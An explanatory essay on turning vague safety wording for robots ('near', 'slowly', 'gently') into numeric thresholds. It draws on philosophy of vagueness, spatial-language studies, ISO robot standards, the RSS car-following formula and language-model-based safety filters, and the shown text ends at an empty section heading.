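# Vague and context-dependent wording in robot safety rules

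## Why "near", "away from" and "gently" have no fixed threshold

People usually state safety rules for robots in everyday words. A household robot may have to keep hot pans away from children, move slowly in a hallway and set glasses down gently. Such words work well between people because the listener fills in the distance, speed or force without noticing. A robot cannot act on them until somebody ties them to measurable quantities and picks a number. Researchers call the first step grounding.

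The rule "keep the cup of water away from the laptop" gives no minimum distance. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robot arms that take instructions in natural language, divides such a robot into three modules. A language module interprets the instruction, a perception module estimates the state of the scene, and a control module converts the resulting task specification into movements. Suppose the perception module correctly estimates that the cup is 24 cm from the laptop. The control module still needs a minimum distance to compare this with, because the arm may carry on if the minimum is 15 cm but must turn back if it is 40 cm.

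Other words, such as "slowly", also lack a fixed threshold. Yao and colleagues mention an assistive robot user who explains that they have a "trach" (a breathing tube in the neck) and have to eat slowly. The pace matters for medical reasons, but the user gives no figure in seconds per spoonful.

A statement such as "the cup is away from the laptop" becomes a safety predicate once a system can evaluate it as true or false. Its threshold, written θ (theta), is the number at which it changes between true and false.

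### The one-centimetre argument

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes borderline cases that better inquiry could settle from those that no inquiry could. Robots encounter both kinds. A blurry camera image may leave it unclear whether a cup is 29 or 31 cm from a laptop, which a better sensor could settle, but no sensor could settle whether 30 cm counts as "away".

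A cup 100 cm from a laptop is clearly away from it. Moving the cup 1 cm closer surely cannot change that, so the cup is still away from the laptop at 99 cm, and by the same reasoning at 98 cm and 97 cm. After 100 such steps, we reach the absurd conclusion that a cup touching the laptop is away from it. The reasoning also works in reverse. A cup touching the laptop is not away from it, and if 1 cm never makes a difference, neither is a cup at 100 cm.

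Vague words like "near" give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the ancient version used grains of wheat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), the argument needs a series of values ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring values must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not apply at the other. Distances meet these conditions for "near", and speeds meet them for "slowly".

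The suspicious premise is that one centimetre never matters. Rejecting it means accepting that at some distance the cup is "away from" the laptop, but one centimetre closer it is not. That sounds absurd as a claim about English, but a controller with θ = 30 cm works exactly this way, since a cup passes at 30 cm and fails at 29 cm. A person can leave the 30 cm case undecided, but a controller that evaluates the predicate many times a second needs an output every time.

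A designer who adds an intermediate band, say from 20 to 40 cm, in which the cup counts as neither "near" nor "away", must defend two thresholds instead of one. It is no clearer where the unclear cases begin than where "away" ends, a difficulty that philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

### Three things that look like vagueness

A phrase is ambiguous when it has several meanings. "Put the cup to the left of the laptop" may mean the speaker's left or the left of someone facing the speaker. Dobnik and Kelleher (2018), in *Modular Mechanistic Networks*, point out that such phrases depend on a viewpoint that speakers often leave unstated. Adding "my left" resolves the ambiguity by stating what the speaker already meant.

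A speaker can't settle a borderline case just by intending a word to have a sharper meaning, according to the vagueness entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen this way. They can stipulate that sense for some purpose, and others can then judge the stipulation by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves, but not by whether it is true. A designer who writes 30 cm into the code as the threshold for "away from" is making such a stipulation. Nobody can show that 30 cm is the true meaning, but it is easy to show that 2 cm is a bad choice, since it counts clear cases of "near" as "away".

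The Stanford entry distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats lexical vagueness as a form of ambiguity, in which one expression is related to many more exact ones. The disagreement has some practical importance when a robot told to stay "away from" something asks its user "how far?" If the phrase is ambiguous between 25 cm, 26 cm and so on, the user already had one of those distances in mind. On the Stanford entry's view, the user may have had no exact distance in mind, and would have to choose one to answer.

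Missing detail is also different from vagueness. The rule about the cup leaves out whether the cup is full, whether the laptop is open, and whether the robot may carry the cup half a metre above the keyboard. Even if the speaker added all these details, the rule would still have borderline cases.

Context dependence means that the cut-off changes with the object, the task, the setting or the speaker. Context dependence and vagueness usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a vague phrase still has borderline cases after the context is fixed. Examples are "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" and "away from this laptop, with this cup, on this desk, today". An engineer therefore has to find out which context applies and then choose a number within the range the context leaves open.

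### Where philosophers put the cut-off

One reply to the paradox is that a sharp cut-off exists but nobody can know where it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known recent defender of this view, holds that a vague word's boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, in a way too complex for anyone to trace. On this view there is a correct θ for the cup and the laptop, perhaps 27.3 cm, but no survey will find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even supporters grant the theory is intuitively implausible. The theory's appeal is that it leaves ordinary true-or-false logic unchanged.

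Many others hold that there is no fact about where the threshold lies. Supervaluationists consider all the acceptable ways of making the word precise. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for this cup and this laptop run from 15 to 40 cm. "The cup is away" is then true at 45 cm on every cut-off, false at 10 cm on every cut-off, and neither true nor false at 30 cm. Fuzzy logic instead gives the sentence a degree of truth between 0 and 1. On the supervaluationist view, an engineer can be cautious by requiring 40 cm, because beyond that distance the cup is away on every acceptable cut-off. However, the choice of exactly 40 cm is hard to justify, because the range of acceptable cut-offs has no sharp ends either.

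Diana Raffman's theory is less tidy and perhaps closer to how people talk. She argues that in any one context, speakers can stop applying a vague word at any of several equally permissible points. Speakers going down a list of ballerinas' ages may stop saying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5 without making a mistake. Similarly, two careful designers could set the threshold for "away from" at 25 cm and 30 cm, and both would be using the phrase competently. But a shared safety rule needs a number that binds both designers, and the language doesn't provide one.

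Other theories hold that the cut-off moves with context. Delia Graff Fara tied it to the speaker's interests. Two cherry trees of nearly equal height count as the same height for someone choosing a tree for the yard, because telling them apart would take more effort than it is worth. Raffman's earlier work concerned the order in which people meet the cases. Someone who goes step by step from blue to green and then turns back keeps saying "green" for some shades they called "blue" a moment before, and an experiment Raffman ran with two psychologists confirmed the pattern. If "near" behaves like "green", the distance at which a person starts or stops calling the cup near will depend on whether the cup is approaching or moving away.

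None of these theories gives an engineer a value for θ. Fara's comes closest to being usable because it directs attention to what the speaker stands to lose.

### Tall for what, near to what

Linguists have worked out the role of context most fully for gradable adjectives, words like "tall" and "big" that describe qualities that come in degrees. On the standard account, whether such a word applies to a thing depends on what the thing is compared with, called the comparison class. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) gives the example of Phobos, which is big for a moon of Mars but small for a celestial body of the Solar System.

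*A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* (2019) expresses this in notation. For a predicate F and a comparison class A, the threshold is θ_F(A), and "Mary is tall" means that Mary's height is at least θ_tall. "Short" means a height of at most some value. In safety rules, "away from" behaves like "tall". A cup that satisfies a limit of 40 cm also satisfies every smaller limit, so a designer who is unsure of the threshold can set it too high and lose only space. "Near" behaves like "short", so under a rule such as "stay near the patient" it is more cautious to set the threshold too low.

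*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes models of a listener who reasons about why a speaker chose certain words. In the model for adjectives, the listener computes the threshold for "tall" from the spread of heights within the comparison class. If the listener is unsure of the class, they infer that too, for instance by weighing "tall for a basketball player" against "tall for a person".

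This works well for "tall", but it is doubtful for a safety rule. Applied to the cup, it would define "away from" by how far cups usually stand from laptops, and many people drink coffee close to their laptops. The usual distance may be unsafe, so the threshold also has to depend on the rule's purpose.

The distance that counts as "near" depends on the hazard, the task and the setting. A lit candle half a metre from a curtain is near it because the flame might reach the fabric, but a damp sponge 10 cm away would hardly be called near because it poses no comparable hazard. A robot handing someone a mug has to bring its gripper within a few centimetres of their fingers, but the same gap would be alarming if the robot were only passing by. A cart that passes a metre from a warehouse worker is unremarkable, but one that passes a metre from a hospital bed with a drip line hanging beside it is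 near.

### What people do when asked

Psychologists have measured some of this using spatial templates, which Dobnik and Kelleher trace to work by Logan and Sadler in 1996. To make a template, researchers place an object at many positions around a reference object and record how well a phrase such as "near the laptop" fits at each. The resulting map shows degrees of fit across the area. Other objects in the scene, obstructions to the view, and the viewer's attention can all change the map.

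A smooth map of averaged ratings for "near" could come from people who each apply a sharp threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with "tall". If the threshold is sharp but varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the chance that a man exceeds it is about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. These probabilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve even though every threshold is sharp.

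"Near" can describe vastly different distances. *The influence of geometrical and non-geometrical features*, by van der Zee, Adams and Niemi, opens with the examples of Mercury being near the Sun, at roughly 30 million miles, and a plant being near the window, at 2 cm. The larger distance is more than two trillion times the smaller.

Their experiment covered a much smaller range of distances. They showed 85 English-speaking and 89 Finnish-speaking students photographs of object pairs on a projection screen, with the objects either 9 or 78 cm apart. The students rated sentences such as "The nut is near the spanner" from 1 (highly appropriate) to 7 (highly inappropriate). Distance had the largest effect on the ratings. Sentences with "near" or its Finnish counterpart averaged 1.74 at 9 cm and 6.17 at 78 cm.

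The experiment compared pairs of objects that are used together, like a pencil and a sharpener, with pairs that are not, like a pencil and a matchbox. With nothing between the objects, English speakers found "near" more acceptable than "far" for the pairs used together and showed no such preference for the others. Finnish speakers showed the reverse pattern, which van der Zee and colleagues had predicted from the grammar of *lähellä*, the Finnish word for "near". So an object's use affects the choice of word, and how it does so may depend on the language. Because the experiment tested only two distances, 9 and 78 cm, it cannot show where between them people switch words, or by how many centimetres an object's use would shift that point.

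In *Context affects scale selection for proximity terms*, Burigo and Coventry (2010) ran three experiments on whether a third object sets the scale for "near" and "far". Summing up this line of work, van der Zee and colleagues conclude that other objects do set the scale. This is awkward for the rule about the cup, since putting a stapler on the desk could change what a person means by "near the laptop" without changing the risk of a spill.

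*How Near is Near?* (Danofsky, 1976), an early computer science memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented a system for understanding "near" and "far". The system took into account the purpose of the judgement, the dimensions of the objects, the absolute distance, and the distance relative to other objects, ranges and standards. A threshold still has to depend on roughly these factors. The memo also covered phrases such as "very near" and "much nearer than", and Danofsky expected most of the ideas to apply to any continuous measurable quantity, such as size or time.

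### From the word to the controller

Write x for the state of the robot and its surroundings, and d(x) for the distance between cup and laptop in that state. The rule then becomes

d(x) ≥ θ(object, task, setting).

A rule against placing a cup "near" a laptop has to specify how distance is measured as well as a threshold. If the laptop is 35 cm wide and the cup is 8 cm wide, a cup touching the laptop's side is 0 cm away edge to edge and 21.5 cm away centre to centre. A 20 cm threshold would forbid that position under the edge-to-edge measure but allow it under the centre-to-centre one.

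"Slowly" works the same way, with speed in place of distance and the inequality reversed. "Gently" is harder because it has no single obvious quantity, so someone has to choose one before anyone can debate the threshold. It might mean a low peak force, a low speed on contact, or no sudden jerks, and a robot can set a glass down with little force and still jolt the wine out of it.

The threshold θ on the right side is a function, and nobody has written down its general form. Dobnik and Kelleher found no general theory of how the many influences on spatial words combine. In practice, a designer fixes θ in advance, a language model sets it based on the scene, or the people who used the words specify it.

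Once θ has a value, control engineers have well-developed tools for enforcing it. The safe set contains every state that the rule allows. For θ = 30 cm, that means every arrangement in which the cup is at least 30 cm from the laptop. A safety filter sits between the motors and the program that plans the robot's movements. If a planned command keeps the robot in the safe set, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that does.

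To act before it is too late, many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. The simplest choice here is the remaining margin, h(x) = d(x) − θ. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In plain words, the cup may approach the laptop only at a speed proportional to the margin that is left, and with no margin left it may not approach at all.

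With α = 2 per second and θ = 30 cm, the cup may close in at up to 100 cm per second when it is 80 cm away, at up to 20 cm per second when it is 40 cm away, and not at all at 30 cm. If θ is 10 cm instead, the limit at 40 cm triples to 60 cm per second. The threshold therefore affects how the arm moves well before the cup reaches it. With either threshold, a cup that starts inside the safe set stays there if the engineers' model of the arm is accurate and the motors are strong enough to carry out the filter's commands.

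## Fixing the number in advance: safety standards and safe-distance formulas

In factories, a committee of experts usually chooses the threshold before the robot arrives. The committee publishes a number or a formula, and the robot's controller enforces it. The number is stipulated, like the designer's 30 cm for the cup, but many people have had the chance to criticize it before anyone's safety depends on it.

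### The case for deciding early

When a safety rule fixes a number in advance, anyone with the right instruments can check whether a robot meets it. *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol from the European robot safety project COVR, has the tester let the robot stop completely, measure the gap between it and the object it has to avoid, and compare that gap with a target from the risk assessment. Two laboratories that run this test should reach the same verdict, but if the rule were only "don't get too close", they could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the robot had passed.

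A published number also helps manufacturers and inspectors. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed the European version of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, in its Official Journal. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, because of this listing, authorities presume that a robot built to the standard meets the parts of EU machinery law that the standard covers. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) calls the standard "one voluntary means" of conforming, so a manufacturer may define "slow" differently, but must then show for itself that its robot meets the law.

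Numerical limits also help insurers. After an injury, an insurer can compare the robot's logged speed with a limit in millimetres per second more easily than with a requirement to move "slowly". DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, ran the research project behind many of the limits on contact between robots and people.

Finally, people can argue about the number before anyone switches the robot on. According to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), experts from over 20 countries spent close to eight years on the latest revision of ISO 10218. But the argument is less public than it could be, because ISO (2025) charges 227 Swiss francs for the second part alone.

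### "Slow" becomes 250 millimetres per second

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot arm as the manufacturer delivers it. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. New editions of both parts replaced the 2011 versions in February 2025.

IBF Solutions lists reduced speed among the mandatory safety functions in the new Part 2. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, chooses a speed limit of at most 250 mm/s for the application. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-controls maker KEBA, adds that most robots must now safely monitor this limit when someone operates them manually at reduced speed.

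The same figure helps define a new category of weak robots. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a Class I arm has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. These must be the arm's physical limits, so a fast arm whose speed is limited only by software doesn't qualify. All other industrial robots belong to Class II and need more reliable safety functions.

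The revision also added cybersecurity requirements. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, up from just a few in 2011. The biggest change for people who work beside robots is that ISO 10218 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification with a formula for safe distances and limits for contact. Machine Design expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually.

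The new Part 1 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Ferraro and colleagues explain that collaboration is now a property of the application, so an integrator could in principle build a collaborative application around any industrial robot. This makes sense, because an arm that is harmless with a foam pad on the end may be dangerous with a blade.

### "Too close" becomes a formula

The 250 mm/s ceiling is the same whoever is standing nearby. The protective separation distance, by contrast, changes from moment to moment. It is the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before it reaches an approaching person. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

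S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot detects them and comes to a stop.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
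- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

If the robot brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses this to simplify the formula. With v_r for the robot's speed, v_h for the person's speed, t_1 for the reaction time and t_2 for the stopping time, it becomes

S = (v_r + v_h) t_1 + (v_r/2 + v_h) t_2 + C + Z_d + Z_r.

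Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react and the robot then takes 0.3 s to stop. In those 0.4 s, the person covers 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. The gap must therefore be at least 0.89 m, plus the allowances C, Z_d and Z_r. The robot's position error (Z_r) is typically about 0.1 mm, which an engineer can ignore, but the error in the person's position (Z_d) depends on the scanner and may be much larger.

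If the robot slows to 0.25 m/s but still takes 0.3 s to stop, the distance falls only to 0.70 m, because the person has just as long to walk towards it. But a slower arm usually stops sooner. If it brakes at the same rate as before, it stops in 0.075 s, and the distance falls to 0.31 m. The person's walking accounts for 0.28 m of that, so slowing the robot helps mainly by giving the person less time to walk into it.

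With the same brakes and the same walking speed, the distance in metres before allowances is

S = 0.16 + 0.58 v_r + 0.15 v_r².

An engineer can also use the formula to find the maximum speed allowed at a given distance. If a person is 0.60 m away and the allowances are small, the robot may move at up to about 0.65 m/s. It can therefore keep working at a lower speed when someone comes closer, so engineers don't have to set a single threshold for "too close".

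The formula still contains judgements, such as how fast a person will approach. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards, supplies constants for this speed, and Drives and Controls gives 2 m/s as one of them. Using 2 m/s for the person in the first example raises the distance from 0.89 to 1.05 m.

The reaction time matters even more. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, note that observer systems external to the robot do the monitoring, so their delays count too. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that these delays must include worst-case execution times. If a neural network usually finds a person within 0.1 s but occasionally needs 0.3 s, the engineer has to use 0.3 s, which adds 0.52 m to the safe distance in the first example.

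### "Gently" becomes force and pressure

DGUV (2019) explains that ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for force and pressure. Each limit has one value for a body part that the robot clamps and another for a body part that it pushes aside. "Gentle" contact therefore means staying within up to four values at any one place on the body.

Force and pressure need separate limits because the same force can produce very different pressures, depending on the contact area. A force of 50 N gives a pressure of 1 N/cm² through a padded surface of 50 cm², but 100 N/cm² through an edge of 0.5 cm². According to IBF Solutions, the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged parts and the force limits for large or padded surfaces.

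All these limits rest on the principle that contact must not hurt, so researchers had to measure where pain begins. DGUV's researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. An automatic device pressed a small probe against 29 places on each person's body. The subjects pressed a button when the pressure became painful, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). The standard-setters then selected pressure values from the range of results.

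Setting the limit still required people to interpret the vague word "gently". The subjects decided where pain begins, and the committee decided which part of the spread in their answers should count. But anyone who objects to the limit can find out who made each decision and on what evidence.

The evidence was weaker for some limits than for others. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* points out that the limits from the Mainz study apply only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that the limits for impacts came from surveys of earlier literature. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, objected in a report for DGUV that nobody had verified such limits in experiments with people. Its researchers then tested over 100 people with a pendulum and a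 pressing device, and proposed replacement limits for all 29 places on the body.

The limits vary a good deal across the body. One set of pressure limits in a table from Fraunhofer IFF (2019) includes 110 N/cm² for the temple, 130 N/cm² for the forehead and 210 N/cm² for the lowest neck vertebra. A single limit for the whole body would have to be low enough for the temple, which would make it needlessly strict almost everywhere else.

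The new Class I robots have a single limit, and Ferraro and colleagues checked whether it is low enough. A force of 50 N on a contact area of 0.5 cm² gives 100 N/cm², which is below the Mainz pain thresholds everywhere on the body. They also found that the final draft specified a minimum contact area of 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another. The same force on the larger area gives half the pressure. They asked for a clarification, which they could do only because the number and the test method are written down.

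### A safe following distance for cars

The law expects drivers to take "reasonable care", a vague standard that courts gradually define through accident cases. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose an exact interpretation for automated vehicles, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They express five common-sense rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind", mathematically.

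To avoid hitting the car in front, a driver must leave enough room to stop if that car brakes hard. RSS defines the minimum gap as

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ (rho) to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

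Suppose one car is following another, both at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 0.3 g during that time, where g is the acceleration of a falling object. The rear car can then brake at 0.6 g, and the front car can brake at 1.0 g. The rear car travels 12.9 m before it brakes and another 59.5 m while braking. The front car stops within 31.9 m, so the gap has to be at least 40.5 m.

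The safe distance is very sensitive to the braking rates. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated it for many combinations of these rates, keeping speed and response time the same.

| Weakest braking of the rear car | Gap if the front car brakes at up to 1.0 g | Gap with no limit on the front car's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g (ice) | 695 m | 727 m |
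| 0.1 g | 338 m | 370 m |
| 0.3 g | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6 g | 41 m | 72 m |
| 1.0 g | 17 m | 49 m |

The familiar advice to stay two seconds behind gives 50 m at this speed. If the front car brakes at 1.0 g, that is slightly less than the 52 m the formula requires for a rear car that can brake at only 0.5 g, and three times what it requires for a rear car that brakes at 1.0 g.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the front car can brake extremely hard covers more real situations but makes the rear car very timid. In the extreme case, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, as in the right-hand column. Mathematics alone can't determine how hard a driver should expect others to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these rates to reasonable values, which may differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and for human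 and robotic drivers.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into "concrete and checkable conditions" that guarantee, as a mathematical theorem, that a car following them avoids collisions. The guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the rear car may hit it despite having kept the required distance. The limit is also sharp, so a gap one centimetre too short counts as dangerous, whereas a graded penalty for it would be very small.

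Outsiders have also been able to check the formula. Koopman and colleagues found that it can miss collisions that happen before the cars stop, because it compares only their final positions. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 1.0 g but the front car manages only 0.3 g. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the rear car needs much less room to stop. However, the front car starts braking half a second earlier, and the rear car may even speed up in that time. The rear car gains about 1.4 m on the front car before its stronger braking takes effect, so the cars would crash if the gap were smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) examines RSS further with formal verification and testing.

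### Where the numbers run out

ISO 10218 won't help a household robot carrying a cup over a laptop. According to ISO's summary, Part 2 excludes household products, service robots, any setting open to the public, and inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. Even if the standard applied at home, its speed and contact limits would protect only people's bodies. A robot could stay within all of those limits while lowering a full cup onto the keyboard at 100 mm/s, as long as it touched nobody.

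The contact limits may not transfer to the home either. The Mainz researchers tested healthy people between 18 and 66, so their results provide little evidence about toddlers or frail 85-year-olds. A manufacturer that applied the limits to a household robot would have a precise number without the evidence that justifies it in a factory.

Another objection is that a single cautious value can prevent useful work. Koopman and colleagues point out that other drivers would hardly tolerate a car that leaves a kilometre of space on a warm summer day because hills are sometimes icy. Traffic would be permanently gridlocked if cars had to assume that every parked car hid a child about to run out. The problem is milder in factories. *Human–Machine Differentiation* deals with robots that share their workspace with people, automated vehicles and other machines. A robot that can't tell them apart has to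 slow down for a delivery cart as if it were a person.

Defenders of fixed numbers can reply that the formula need not be that crude. The separation distance already depends on the speeds of the person and the robot, and RSS allows different braking rates for different roads. Koopman and colleagues go further and divide driving conditions into small regions, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hill, each with its own worst case. The car uses the limits for its current region. If a ball rolls into the street, the car switches to a region in which a child is likely to follow and slows right down.

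I think this answers much of the objection about over-caution, at least for driving.

Engineers can prove that the car is safe within each region, but the car must still recognise which region it is in. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

Someone could write a formula for the cup as well. Suppose the robot carries it at 0.5 m/s, half a metre above the desk, and drops it. The cup falls for about 0.32 s and travels 16 cm sideways. If it holds 250 ml of water, which spreads into a round puddle 3 mm deep, the puddle reaches another 16 cm. If we ignore splashes, the cup should stay at least 32 cm from the laptop. For an espresso cup holding 60 ml, 24 cm would be enough.

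But this formula covers only liquid spilt on a flat desk, and the robot has to know how full the cup is. A formula for a candle near a curtain would have to account for flame height, draughts and the fabric. No comparable standard formula exists for the spill or the candle, or for how far a robot should stay from a patient's drip line, how smoothly it should set down a glass of wine, or how slowly it should feed someone with a breathing tube. Committees can justify years of work on a hazard that recurs in thousands of factories and depends on a few measurable quantities. A home contains too many combinations of objects and hazards for them to work through, so engineers who build household robots often have to choose constants themselves, even when a language model interprets the scene.

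## Letting a language model set the limit from the scene

Several research groups avoid choosing every constant by hand by giving part of the job to language models, or to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. The software gives the model images of the scene or a list of the objects in it, and the model's answer helps determine where the robot may go and how fast.

### Why ask a model at all

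Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* that some limits become known only when a robot is working in a particular home. For example, someone who is exercising may want a cleaning robot to stay off the mat, and someone else may not want it to drive over an expensive rug. The floor plan doesn't show these preferences, and the software that maps obstacles treats a rug much like bare floor.

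Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give the example of a wet floor sign. A robot that only avoids obstacles will steer around the sign and across the wet floor. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will work can't list every such cue, so Ravichandran and colleagues want the robot to infer the rules from its camera images.

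The rules also depend on what the robot is carrying. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, describe an arm that may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. They consider 12 spatial relations, including "above", "under" and "around". One of their demonstrations has 17 objects on a table, so there are 204 yes-or-no questions about each thing the arm might pick up. Answering them by hand would be tedious, but software can ask a language model all of them.

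Finally, users rarely know how to change a controller's settings. Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, want someone in a hospital to be able to say "go slower" without understanding the mathematics behind the robot's movements.

These arguments work best for deciding which hazards matter. A language model has learned from many texts in which water ruins electronics, but probably from very few that give a safe distance in centimetres between a cup and a laptop. It therefore matters whether the model or an engineer supplies the number. In some systems the model does, for example by setting a buffer of 0.5 m. In others the model only picks a label such as "caution", and an engineer has already decided how that label affects the robot's speed.

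### When the model writes the number

In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built a system for mobile robots in which a language model fills in a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. If a nurse says "be quiet around the patient's bed", the model might enter "bed", 1.0 m and 0.3 m/s. Other software finds the bed in the camera images and marks it on a map. A safety filter then simulates possible movements and overrides any command that would soon break the rule.

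They sort instructions into three classes, each with its own formula for the safety margin. In these formulas, d is the distance to the object, v is the robot's speed and ω (omega) is its turning speed.

- For spatial exclusion, such as "avoid the swimming pool", the formula is d.
- For kinematic modulation, such as "reduce speed near the sofa", it is min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω).
- For abstract intent, such as "be extra careful near stairs", it is max(d, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω)).

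In each case the system subtracts the buffer, and the robot breaks the rule if the result is zero or less. Taking the minimum of two margins requires both conditions to hold, so the robot has to drive slowly and turn slowly, while taking the maximum requires only one. The stairs rule uses the maximum, so a robot near the stairs counts as safe if it is far enough away or slow enough. With a buffer of 1 m and a limit of 0.3 m/s, it could pass the stairs at full speed from 2 m away but would have to slow down at 0.5 m.

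Reading "careful" as a speed limit is sensible, but a slow robot satisfies it at any distance from the stairs, even on the edge of the top step, so another constraint has to keep the robot from falling.

The printed formula for "reduce speed near the sofa" doesn't contain the distance to the sofa. If the buffer is zero, the robot has to drive slowly everywhere in the house. If the buffer is 0.5 m and the speed limit is 0.5 m/s, the system subtracts metres from metres per second, and even a parked robot breaks the rule, because 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0. The stairs formula has the same problem with units. It works as described only if the buffer comes off the distance alone:

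max(d − buffer, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω)) > 0.

This corrected version would also express "slowly near the sofa", with the buffer as the threshold for "near" and v_max as the threshold for "slowly". The software may well do something like this, but the trials can't confirm it, because a robot that moved slowly throughout the house would also follow the rule about the sofa, if it reached its goal in time.

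The engineers also have some influence over the limit. One version of the filter lets the planner's command through only while the predicted margin stays above 0.25, a constant that matches the robot's radius in metres. This adds 25 cm to the buffer the model wrote for a distance rule. If the model had set a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, the same constant would make the filter step in at 0.25 m/s.

Feng and colleagues tested the form-filling by giving GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 12 instructions five times each. They judged its constraints correct in 52 of the 60 attempts, and in the other eight it asked the user for clarification. They report no reference distances for words like "near", so this result mainly shows that the model can identify the right object and the right type of rule. A separate test is needed to check whether its distances match what people mean.

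They then ran the whole system in simulated homes and gardens, five times for each instruction.

| Type of instruction | Runs | Robot respected the rule | Robot also reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object or area | 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Slow down near or on something | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Several rules at once | 15 | 93% | 73% |
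| Vague intent | 10 | 100% | 60% |

The two vague instructions were "Be extra careful near stairs" and "Fruits can fall from the trees". The second states only a hazard, so the model has to infer the rule. The robot never broke the resulting rules, but it ran out of time in four of ten runs. In two, the perception software had marked too large an area as forbidden. In the other two, the filter kept overriding the planner although a permitted path existed. With a filter that checked only for collisions, the robot followed neither instruction in any run.

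The distance category combines "Maintain 0.25 m margin from cars" with "Stay away from chairs". Only the second requires the model to choose a threshold, so the 100% result is weak evidence of how well it chooses distances. Feng and colleagues also tried the system on a real robot in a cluttered office, with the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk". Following that instruction requires a good map of the desk but hardly any judgement about a threshold.

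### A planner that treats distance as a preference

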